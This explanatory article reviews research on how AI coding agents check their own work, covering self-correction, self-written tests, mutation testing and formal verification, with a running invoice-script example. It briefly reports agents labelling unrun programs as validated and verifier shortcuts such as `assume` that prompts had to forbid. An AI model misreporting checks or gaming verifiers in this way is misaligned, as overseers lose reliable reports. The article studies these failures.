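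Error counts can also be low because the checker enforces few rules. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested mostly older or smaller models on the same problems in four languages. It counted 23,416 compilation failures in Rust but 6,996 in Java, partly because Rust's compiler enforces more rules.

Agents may not run these checks unless they are made to. *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?*, a post from the makers of Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, reports that models called the built-in checker in only about 3–22% of coding conversations. This is a vendor's count from Amazon's own staff, so it is only tentative evidence. Running the checker automatically after each edit would avoid the problem.

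### What a clean result is worth

In the invoice job, the six-field rule catches the broken row but none of the other four errors. The script that stops at a missing due date is valid code, the wrong euro amounts are numbers in the right column, and the unwanted reminders and the harsher ones are well-formed letters.

Agents that call several tools in sequence make similar mistakes. In an example from *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to book a hotel without a pool and passes "-pool" as a preference. The booking function requires text, and "-pool" is text, so the program finishes without an error.

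Passing a check is stronger evidence that work is correct when the check can catch a larger share of the errors. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates are wrong and ten of those do not parse. A parser removes the ten, leaving 60 correct candidates out of 90, so a pass raises the chance that a candidate is correct from 60% to 67%. If syntax errors make up only 0.6% of failures, as in *ClassEval-Pro*, a pass raises it to about 60.1%. As models make fewer syntax errors, passing a syntax check becomes weaker evidence that the rest of the work is correct.

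Code that passes a security check can still be insecure. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, gave models the alerts from static analyzers to help them correct their code. On tasks chosen because analyzers raise alerts on them, the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. A separate judge, which the researchers had validated against human assessments, found a significant gain in security in only two of them. On another set of tasks, the analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, reports that using analyzers as the only judge overstates security by a factor of 7 to 21.

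Agents can also follow an alert they should ignore. One set of tasks in the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues required a server setting that accepts outside connections, which an analyzer rule flags as a risk. The models were instructed to put the task first, but in 79 of 83 cases they removed the setting, which typically left the application unreachable. By contrast, the random rejections in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment rarely led to broken code. An alert that names a specific change may be more dangerous than a random rejection because the agent can satisfy it by making that change.

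The wording of the result also matters. In a demonstration with data on New York park events, the system in *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* again marked a program as validated without running it, then sent it on for use in a dashboard. The label "Syntax, imports and data layout passed; not run" would have shown the reader what the system had checked.

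## Rereading the work without new evidence

In many reviews, the model rereads its own work and thinks further, with only the information it had when it wrote it. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction*. It needs no tools, tests or documents, but it also lacks the independent rule that a parser checks output against. Unlike a parser, it could in principle notice a wrong result or an ignored instruction. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether it does.

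### Four ways to reread

The common procedures divide the work differently:

- **"Check your answer".** A single instruction follows the answer, and the model replies with a verdict and, if necessary, a new answer.
- **Critique, then revise.** The model lists the problems in one reply and rewrites the work in the next, as in Self-Refine.
- **Step-by-step rechecking.** The model judges each step in turn and sees only the work up to that step.
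- **Separate verification questions.** The model writes questions about the facts and calculations that the work relies on, answers them with the work out of view, and compares. This method is called Chain-of-Verification, and hiding the work prevents the model from copying a mistake into its answers.

More elaborate forms of rereading are not clearly better. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had models look for errors in worked solutions. The models raised far more false alarms on error-free solutions when they wrote an argument about every step than when they gave one verdict on the whole solution. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra judgement is another chance to see an error that isn't there. When Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tried verification questions on eight models in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization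 of Errors in LLMs*, the detection rate rose slightly, from 55% to 59%, with no increase in false alarms.

### The answer key in the early experiments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reused question sets on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with its comments in view. In the earlier papers, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process once they matched. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this stopping rule. Without it, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

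| Model and questions | First answer | Reviewed, with the answer key deciding when to stop | Reviewed twice, without the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Only answers that are wrong according to the answer key go back for revision, so the review catches every error, raises no false alarms and can't spoil a correct answer. Under those conditions, even guessing raises the score. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a model that picked at random among the options not yet rejected would correct half of its wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the reported 89.7%.

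Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. It changed a far larger share of its answers to common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues think this is because the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

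Rereading did sometimes work. One problem asks for the cost of gift bags, at $2 each, for a party with 16 invited guests. A quarter of the guests won't come, so the problem allows 0.75 bags per invited guest. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent quarter and then also multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. On review it reached the correct $24, although its explanation wrongly identified the 0.75 figure, which came from the problem, as the error.

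Another early gain disappeared once the original instructions were complete. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, the model had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not make clear that it had to use all of them. The review then had the model look for missing words, which supplied that requirement. When Huang and colleagues repeated this, review raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement in the first prompt, the share was 81.8% before any review, and the same review lowered it to 75.1%.

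### The case for self-correction

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed the losses on the wording of the review. An instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some. In their example, a model is asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly answers "field". When told to find problems, it responds that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate one, it keeps "field". Liu and colleagues also turned off the randomness in the models' output, since it can change a verdict.

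With these two changes, the losses disappeared. Across six sets of questions, the "find problems" wording lowered GPT-4's average accuracy from 89.1% to 80.5%, while the neutral wording raised it to 89.7%. The neutral wording raised average accuracy for all four models in the main experiment by 0.6 to 1.1 points, and the gains were statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that rereading can help because a review gives the model more reasoning to draw on before it commits to an answer, much as an instruction to think step by step does. GPT-3.5 answered 75.35% of the common-sense questions correctly when it gave no explanation. A review in which it reasoned before giving a verdict raised this to 75.92%, the same score it got by explaining its first answer. When it gave the verdict before the reasons, accuracy fell to 74.77%. Both review scores differ from the original 75.35%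 by only seven of the 1,221 questions, so they are weak evidence for the explanation.

Gains were much larger in their test of the Qwen 2.5 models. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 73.7% to 85.4% on average. But its first answers were worse than those of the 3-billion-parameter version, which started at 80.6%, so the review may mostly have made up for an unusually poor first round.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Huang and colleagues had also tried neutral wording with the randomness turned off. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on 200 maths problems went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one problem. Llama-2, a weaker model, lost accuracy under every wording. Neutral wording removed most of the harm for the better models of the time, but it gave them no new way to tell which answers were wrong, and the gains stayed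 close to zero.

### Finding errors and fixing them

Tyen and colleagues tested models' ability to find errors separately from their ability to correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model, for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. People marked the first wrong step in most of the solutions, and a program did so for one very regular task. In one solution, PaLM 2 lost the word "hypochlorite" while merging two partial lists. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, so these errors were not subtle. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.87% of the solutions.

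Fixing an error whose location was known went better. A program deleted the incorrect step, had PaLM 2 write a different one, and let it continue from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18–44% of the wrong answers. Restarting from a random step corrected 5–22%, so knowing the error's location helped considerably.

These results challenge the common assumption that checking a solution is easier than finding one. For a program, it often is. Graph colouring, for example, means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding such a colouring can be hard, but a few lines of code can check one by looking at each connection. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 has the same advantage when it rereads its own solutions. GPT-4 attempted 100 puzzles of each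 kind, reviewed each solution and tried again if it found fault, for up to 15 rounds. The detection and false alarm rates come from larger sets of solutions.

| Task | First solution correct | Correct after self-review | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 89.6% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 93.5% | 95.8% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 55% | 81.4% | 15.5% |
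| Stacking blocks, with renamed actions | 4% | 0% | 99.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, right or wrong. Youden's J was about zero, and the review threw away most of the few correct solutions. Its comments described connections that did not exist. In block stacking J was 0.66, and accuracy rose by 15 points. (The drop from 5% to 3% in the number puzzle is only two puzzles.)

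The renamed version of block stacking is the same puzzle with unrelated words, such as "succumb", for the actions. A program checks both versions equally well, but GPT-4's J fell from 0.66 to 0.02 on the renamed version, so its apparent ability to check a plan must have depended heavily on familiar wording.

Accuracy on block stacking reached 87% when an exact checker replaced GPT-4's own verdict and GPT-4 received a message naming the first error. When GPT-4 got no feedback and just tried again until the checker accepted a solution, accuracy reached 68% within 15 attempts. On the other three tasks, using the checker without feedback worked about as well as using it with feedback, provided GPT-4 got enough attempts. Most of the benefit came from having a reliable verdict, which GPT-4 could not provide when it reviewed its own work.

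### Reasoning models check often and rarely change their answers

These experiments used models from 2023. Since then, developers have trained *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer, often including remarks such as "wait" or "let me check". These models are much better at finding errors, so the finding that models cannot locate simple reasoning errors is out of date. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that, on the solutions Tyen and colleagues collected, OpenAI's o3 correctly located the first error in 64–92% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 17–62% for GPT-4.

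Von Recum and colleagues also interfered with the reasoning of nine open models while they solved problems that all nine could normally solve. One intervention added a wrong step and another added a false mathematical fact. The models usually still reached the right answer, but their reasoning could become more than three times as long. Rewriting the reasoning in a smoother style, which removed many expressions of doubt, lowered accuracy even though the content stayed the same. Expressing doubt appears to help the models start correcting errors. However, all the errors were planted, and models tend to recognise planted errors more often than their own.

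Without outside intervention, most of a model's checking leaves its answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified where eight reasoning models first reached an answer to a maths problem and tracked whether later reflections changed it. More than 90% of those reflections confirmed the first answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17–48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a check would have been more useful.

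Confirming most of the work is not a fault in itself, since a perfect reviewer will confirm 90% of the work if 90% of it is correct. The practical question is whether useful checks can be distinguished from useless ones in advance.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the rechecks that models make along the way, such as recalculating an intermediate result. GPT-5 labelled 85–95% of these rechecks as only confirming what the model already had. The researchers then built a filter to cut unnecessary rechecks. When a small classifier detects that the model is about to recheck something, the filter finds the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 earlier ones. If more than 80% of those were unnecessary, it inserts an instruction to move on.

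| Rechecks suppressed | Change in length of reasoning | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | −11% to −13% | −1.4 to −2.5 points |
| Only those the filter judges unnecessary | −8% to −9% | −0.9 to +0.6 points |

The ranges cover the averages of three models on five sets of maths problems. The paper's headline saving of 20.3% comes from suppressing every recheck on one set, while the filter saved at most 16.8%. Accuracy fell when all rechecks were suppressed, which shows that the few corrective ones matter. The filter kept enough of them to leave accuracy roughly unchanged, but it had learned from competition maths and would need new examples for other work.

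### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave an error uncorrected even when it is able to correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* tests for this by putting the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own response, which the model then continues. The rest of the text is identical, so a model that corrects the user's error evidently has the knowledge needed to correct its own.

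The *blind spot* is the proportion by which success falls when the error is the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − (success with the model's error ÷ success with the user's error)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own response has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The test included solutions to school maths problems and questions as simple as 1 + 1. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

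Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could correct these errors but rarely started to without that word. *Self-Correction Bench* traces this to the examples used in training. In the usual collections of model answers, a typical example contains no expressions such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer polished answers. In two large collections written by reasoning models, a typical example contains 30 to 170 such expressions. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the experiment does not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

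The 64.5% was measured on inserted errors, so it is weak evidence about the errors that models make themselves. A further test took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as if they came from the user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%, so they knew enough to catch at least that many. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, or failed to apply it whether the error appeared as their own or as the user's. Either way, making the work look like someone else's would have helped them catch only a small share of these errors.

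### Numbering the steps

The layout of the work also affects whether a model can find its errors. Samanta and colleagues had their eight models, each with at most 120 billion parameters, write solutions in numbered steps, with a single observation, calculation or deduction in each. If an answer key showed that the result was wrong, the model reread the steps and named the first one that did not follow from the problem and the steps before it. A program cut the solution off just before that step, and the model continued from there. For comparison, the models also reviewed the same solutions as continuous text and quoted the passage they thought was wrong.

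When the steps were numbered, models cut the solution early enough to remove the first error in 36–90% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 17–67% for continuous text. A new continuation was 2.7 times as likely to succeed when the part before it contained no errors. Numbering the steps led to 34% more corrections. Three Claude models located the errors by vote, so the comparison between the two layouts is more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

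The gains shrank when the models had to judge for themselves whether an answer was wrong. They flagged 75.7% of the wrong answers but also 25.1% of the correct ones. The procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of the initially correct ones. At these rates, it improves overall accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of the first answers are correct. As the loop repeated, the models became worse at recognising correct answers that were still under review.

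### Training a model to judge its own work

Developers can use an answer key during training, even though the agent won't have one in real work. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained models on examples that contain up to three wrong attempts before a correct solution. Each wrong attempt is followed by a verdict identifying the mistake. They took the wrong attempts from the model being trained so that it would learn to recognise the kind of errors it makes.

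Ma and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. They compared two reward schemes. The first scores only the final answer, giving 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The second scores every attempt and every verdict separately. A correct attempt earns 1. A verdict earns 1 if it agrees with the answer key and −1 if it approves a wrong attempt or rejects a correct one. They found that rewarding each step was particularly good at making the intermediate attempts and verdicts more accurate, which may suit weaker models, while rewarding only the final answer worked better for stronger ones.

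With about 3,100 of the initial examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 51.0% to 81.6%. This gain is hard to credit to self-checking in particular, because the same model reached 80.2% after training on a similar amount of long solutions from a larger reasoning model.

Models trained only on examples of self-correction may also learn to imitate it without learning to fix errors. Ma and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kumar and colleagues on SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's second attempt. Kumar and colleagues found that models typically fail to learn valid self-correction by imitating examples. Kang and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the amount of reflection in training examples. Models trained on solutions with six successive answers scored about 4 points higher than models trained on solutions cut off after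 the first answer. The extra reflection mainly improved the models' first answers, which accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, while later corrections accounted for only 0.3.

### What a second reading can find

Rereading works best on errors visible in the text, such as slips (counting the absent guests twice), skipped steps (the lost word in the sorting task) and contradictions (a total that doesn't match the amounts above it). A current reasoning model will find many of these, often before it finishes its first answer, which leaves fewer for a separate review.

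Almost all of this evidence comes from maths, puzzles and quiz questions. A maths problem usually contains every fact needed to solve it, so a model that rereads the problem has the facts it needs to check its answer. In office work, a necessary fact may be in a file the agent never opened, so rereading is likely to work less well there than these experiments suggest.

Rereading is least useful against a false assumption that the writer and the reader share. Ma and colleagues noticed that models asked to verify an answer tend to solve the problem again and compare the two results, which can repeat the assumption. They therefore also trained on verdicts reached by examining an answer without solving the problem again. Such a check may expose a faulty step, but it can't supply a missing fact.

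In the invoice job, nothing in the script shows that today's exchange rate is the wrong one. Even a separate verification question, such as "How much is $11,000 in euros?", leads to the same wrong figure. The agent may know that bookkeepers often use the rate on the invoice date, which would be a reason to ask, but it can't tell from the script which rate this company requires. If the user adds the company's policy to the prompt, the agent can find the error by rereading.

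## Running the work against tests the agent wrote

When an agent rereads a program, it predicts what the program will do, and that prediction can be wrong in the same way as the program. If the agent runs the program, it still chooses what to try and how to interpret the result, but the computer produces the result, which can contradict the agent's prediction. For instance, running the invoice script on an invoice with no due date gives the agent an error message with a line number.

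### Tests and printed values

A test runs part of the work on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The agent writes the test, runs it, and reads the output. If the test fails, the agent revises the code and runs the test again. A failure shows only that the code and the test disagree, and the test may be wrong, like the audit script in *ClawLoop* that rejected tied medians.

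Much of the code that agents write in test files doesn't compare the output with an expected value. `print(result)` only displays a value, so the agent has to notice if it is wrong, while `assert result == 42` stops with an error if the value is anything else. Writing an assertion makes the agent state what it expects, and the agent can rerun the assertion after every change without judging the output again.

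In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that test files written by five models had about five times as many statements that printed a value from the running program as assertions (44,196 to 8,796). More than half of each model's assertions required one exact value.

The printed values may still be useful. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) found that giving an agent a generated test to satisfy did not reliably improve its fixes, because the test often covered only part of the reported bug, so a partial fix could pass. It recommends examining what the program did during the test, as human developers do, as well as whether the test passed.

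### Agents that write more tests don't solve more tasks

Chen and colleagues studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An issue counts as solved if the agent's proposed code change, or patch, passes hidden tests. The standard prompt advised agents to test edge cases but left the rest to them.

| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
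|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

These models differ in much more than their testing habits, so the table can't show what the tests contributed. Comparing solved and unsolved tasks doesn't show this either. Across all the models, agents that wrote test files ran them 4.82 times per solved task and 6.45 times per unsolved one, probably because agents keep testing when they are stuck.

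Chen and colleagues ran a better experiment by changing the instructions. They told two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none, then compared each model with its own earlier runs on the same tasks.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks in which the agent switched as told | Change in tasks solved, out of 500 | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2% | 0 | +9.0% |
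| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8% | −5 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | −13 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | −9 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the changes in token use were, except for Gemini's. Kimi made 35.4% fewer calls to the model, and each call was also shorter. This fits the way agents work, because every test and its output stay in the prompt for later calls. GPT-5.2 wrote 19.8% more output tokens and solved 359 tasks with each prompt, although 27 tasks went from unsolved to solved and 27 others went from solved to unsolved. With one run per task and prompt, we can't tell whether the tests caused any of those 54 changes.

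The study doesn't show that agents can skip testing, because it counted only new Python files whose names mark them as tests. An agent that writes no such file can still run the project's existing tests or try out the code in a one-line command, and GPT-5.2 may have done so throughout. The samples also don't rule out real harm, since the 95% interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. And the hidden tests that define "solved" are lenient. When *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened them, a GPT-5.2 agent fell from 71.8% to 56.8%, so an agent's own tests could have prevented errors that the original grading missed. The experiment does show that telling an agent to write test files can use considerable resources for little benefit.

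### How well the tests separate right code from wrong

A useful test of a bug fix has to reject wrong fixes and accept correct ones. Researchers usually apply an easier standard, *fail-to-pass*, which requires a test to fail on the original code and pass on the developers' fix. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) points out that a test can meet this standard while covering only one of the ways the bug can appear.

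*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The library left out the brackets around a denominator of the form 1/X, so 6/(1/2), which is 12, would read 6/1/2, which is 3. One generated test required the exact correct output. Another required only that the output differ from the known wrong output, so it also passed a fix that rearranged the formula and left the cause of the bug in place. A third required the rearranged formula, so it passed the wrong fix and failed the developers' fix.

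The study then measured whether such differences matter. It ran tests from four test-writing systems against deliberately flawed versions of the developers' fix. Fail-to-pass tests were called *rigorous* if they let through few of the flawed versions that the developers' test rejected, and *lax* if they let through many, split at the median. Tests that rejected the developers' fix were called *misaligned*. An agent using GPT-5-mini then attempted the same bugs with and without the test.

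| Kind of test given to the agent | Bugs fixed without the test | Bugs fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 44.5% | 40.9% |

Good tests therefore helped considerably, lax ones made no difference, and misaligned ones did some harm. That could also explain why a general instruction to write tests changes so little, since the lax and misaligned tests may obscure the gains from the good ones.

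Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, used real mistakes instead of planted ones. They collected 82,579 patches that agents had written for 619 tasks, about a third of them correct, and had agents write tests for the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's rejected 85.9% and accepted 66.8%. Test runs without a clear verdict count as neither, so Youden's J is at least 0.39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.53 for Claude Opus 5. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, none of the ten models that judged finished code had a J above 0.15. The two studies used different tasks and models, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that running code gives a reviewer information that reading it does not.

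The low acceptance rates matter because an agent may spoil correct code in response to false alarms, as models did with the security alerts. Some of these false alarms come from gaps in the request. In one task, the web server Caddy had to accept a list of addresses in a setting. The request didn't mention the order of the addresses or what should happen if the setting was empty. The official tests check the order, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored it. Its test also required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests don't require. It passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one.

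Tests written on demand for other agents' patches probably look better than tests an agent writes for its own. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of a Qwen model at the point when a self-test first passed. If the agent had run the project's test file for the affected code, the patch was correct 72% of the time. If it had run only its own script, the patch was correct 60% of the time, but this happened in just 5% of runs, so the margin of error is about 14 points either way. Continuing to work after a false pass rarely helped. In one agent framework, 25–34% of the runs that passed a self-test had a wrong patch, but only 2–6% later reached a correct one.

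Repeated use also weakens a test as evidence. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues that once an agent has revised its code in response to a test, the test is no longer independent validation, because the agent has selected code that passes it. The paper cites an experiment in which 50 of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o, passed generated tests but failed the withheld ones. Those models are older, but the argument about selection applies to any model.

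### When the code and the test share a misreading

Suppose that when the company asks for "June's unpaid invoices", it means the invoices due in June. The agent takes it to mean invoices issued in June, and writes this function and test:

```python
def in_june(invoice):
    return invoice.issued.month == 6

def test_in_june():
    assert in_june(Invoice(issued=date(2026, 6, 10), due=date(2026, 7, 10)))
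    assert not in_june(Invoice(issued=date(2026, 5, 20), due=date(2026, 6, 19)))
```

Both assertions pass, but they are wrong because the list should leave out the first invoice, due in July, and include the second, due in June. More assertions based on the same reading would also pass.

The function also wrongly accepts invoices from June 2025. The agent could easily catch this by asserting that an invoice from the previous year is excluded, since it meant to exclude last June. A test written by the agent compares the code with the agent's own intention, so it can find places where the code departs from that intention but not errors in the intention itself.

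*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* looked for this effect by having GPT-5-mini write a fix and a test in the same session. About 38% of the fixes and 28% of the tests were wrong. If the errors were independent, the fix and the test would both be wrong in 10.6% of cases, but they were both wrong in 19.9%, 1.87 times as often. The paper attributes this to a shared misreading of the bug report. Bug difficulty could also explain some of the excess, because a hard bug makes a wrong fix and a wrong test more likely even if different people write them. One could separate the two explanations by pairing each fix with a test written for the same bug in an unrelated session and seeing how much of the excess remains.

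A lax test, like a misreading, can let a wrong fix pass. In that experiment, 80 of the 166 wrong fixes came with a test that also passed on the developers' fix. Those tests were valid but missed the error, and the agent stopped working once its test passed.

As a precaution, an agent can write the tests from the request before any code exists. This keeps it from copying expected values out of a faulty program, which *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* reports makes tests less likely to detect the fault. *TestExplora* calls the habit of treating existing code as correct a "compliance trap". It gave models the documentation of 482 software projects and had them write tests to find hidden defects without a bug report. The best model's fail-to-pass rate was only 16.06%, so working from the documentation avoids this trap but doesn't make the defects easy to find.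 Writing the tests first also doesn't help if the agent misreads the request. Catching that mistake requires comparing the work with something outside the agent, such as an official test suite.

### Testing a rule on many inputs

An ordinary test checks only the inputs its author thought of. In a *property-based test*, the author states a rule that should hold for every input, and a library such as Hypothesis for Python generates many inputs to try to find one that breaks it. When the library finds one, it looks for a simpler input that still breaks the rule, so the cause is easier to see.

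For the invoice job, one rule might be that every invoice that belongs on the list appears there exactly once, in a row with six fields. If the generator can produce customer names with punctuation and invoices with missing dates, it is likely to test both the stray comma and the missing due date, even if the agent thought of neither.

A test can also catch a wrong result when nobody has worked out the right one, by checking a rule that correct results must follow. For example, the euro value of an old invoice should not depend on the day the script runs. If the test runs the conversion with two different run dates and two different current rates, a script that uses today's rate will return two different values and fail. But the agent has to think of the rule first, and an agent that treats today's rate as correct has no reason to write that test.

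It is also easy to write rules that are too weak. A sorting function that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that the output must be in order, so the test also needs to check that no items are missing. In Chen and colleagues' study, between 17% and 23% of the assertions checked a property of the result, such as whether it contained a certain key, instead of an exact value. On its own, such an assertion still tests only the input the agent gave it.

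### Planting faults to test the tests

A program may pass its test suite (its full set of tests) because it is correct or because the tests are weak. *Mutation testing* helps to tell which. A tool or a model makes copies of the program, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are called mutants, and the share that the tests catch is the *mutation score*.

Mutation score is a more demanding measure than coverage, the share of the program's code that runs during the tests. A test that calls every function but asserts nothing can reach full coverage. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* reports test suites with 100% coverage and a mutation score of 4%.

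*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) applied the method to recent agents. It gave them detailed specifications for 165 command-line programs, with an average of 74 mutants per program, and asked them to write a full test suite from the specification alone. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of the mutants and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, while the other four agents stayed below 40%. Opus 5's tests did not reliably detect broken requirements, although 96.1% of them were valid, meaning that they passed on the correct program. Opus 5 could still implement most of what the specifications described. When it wrote the programs itself, they passed 91.8% of the reference tests.

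Many mutants escaped because the tests never included the relevant input. One program's search command should accept several files, but the mutant ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests gave the command only one file. Other mutants escaped because the assertion was too loose. Opus 5 tested whether a program could produce a completion script for Elvish, a command shell, but checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands. The mutant returned a script for a different shell and passed.

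Giving the agent the correct answers hardly helped its tests catch more mutants. When GPT-5.6 Sol could run the original program while writing its tests, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score only rose from 37.7% to 38.1%. The agent had reliable expected values but still did not try the inputs that would have exposed more mutants. Raising the same model's reasoning setting from the lowest to the highest level tested helped more, increasing the score from 31.3% to 46.5% at about five times the cost. The pooled tests of three models caught 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for the best of the three alone.

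The scores measure how thorough the tests are, not how often an agent detects its own errors. Egashira and colleagues deliberately made the mutants narrow, and 73% of them failed exactly one reference test, whereas a natural error may break several things at once. But the specifications were unusually complete. On 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it had to work from the developers' own documentation.

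Agents can use the same method on their own work. Opus 5 planted faults to help it write tests in 33 of the 165 programs, without being told to. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* turned the idea into a procedure. The agent must write a test that reproduces the bug before it may edit the code. It then writes a fix, produces flawed variants of the fix and runs the test on them. If the new test misses variants that the previous round's test caught, the agent has to strengthen it. GPT-5-mini solved 69.4% of tasks this way, 8.0 percentage points more than when it wrote the fix and test together without these steps.

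The procedure makes a lax test stricter, but its variants all come from the agent's own fix. In the June example, the agent might plant a fault by replacing the issue date with the due date. Its test would reject that variant, even though the company meant the due date.

### Proof and the specification problem

A program that passes every test may still fail on an input the tests don't cover. A machine-checked proof covers every permitted input. The agent writes a specification in a formal language, stating what the program may assume about its input and what must be true of its output. A verifier then checks by logic that the code meets the specification. It doesn't matter that a model wrote the proof, because the verifier rejects any step that doesn't follow.

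The verifier compares the code with the specification, however, and has no access to the request. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, the Dafny study whose syntax errors came up earlier, Faria, Trigo and colleagues show how a correct proof can support the wrong statement. A function should return a position at which a value x occurs in a list, or −1 if x is absent. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 specified two rules:

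- if the result is −1, x is not in the list
- if the result is 0 or more, it is a valid position and x is there

The code was correct and the verifier accepted the proof. But a function that always returned −7 would satisfy the same specification, because neither rule applies to results below −1. In another attempt, the model added a rule that the result must be the first position of x, although the request allowed any position. The verifier accepted this too, because the code happened to return the first position.

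Tests exposed both mistakes. The researchers supplied example calls with known answers, and the verifier checked whether those answers followed from the specification alone. The two-rule version failed every example. To catch the version with the extra rule, the researchers needed a statement that should not be provable, namely that a search for a value occurring twice always returns the first position.

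This kind of failure was uncommon. Of the 165 failed attempts that Faria and colleagues examined, 7 passed the verifier but had a specification too weak for the examples. Together, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 produced annotations that passed the verifier and the examples for 98.2% of the 110 programs within eight attempts, and 96.4% of the specifications were logically equivalent to an expert's. The conditions were favourable because the programs averaged about 23 lines and came with a description, working code and examples that the agent hadn't written. The prompts also had to forbid shortcuts such as `assume`, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof.

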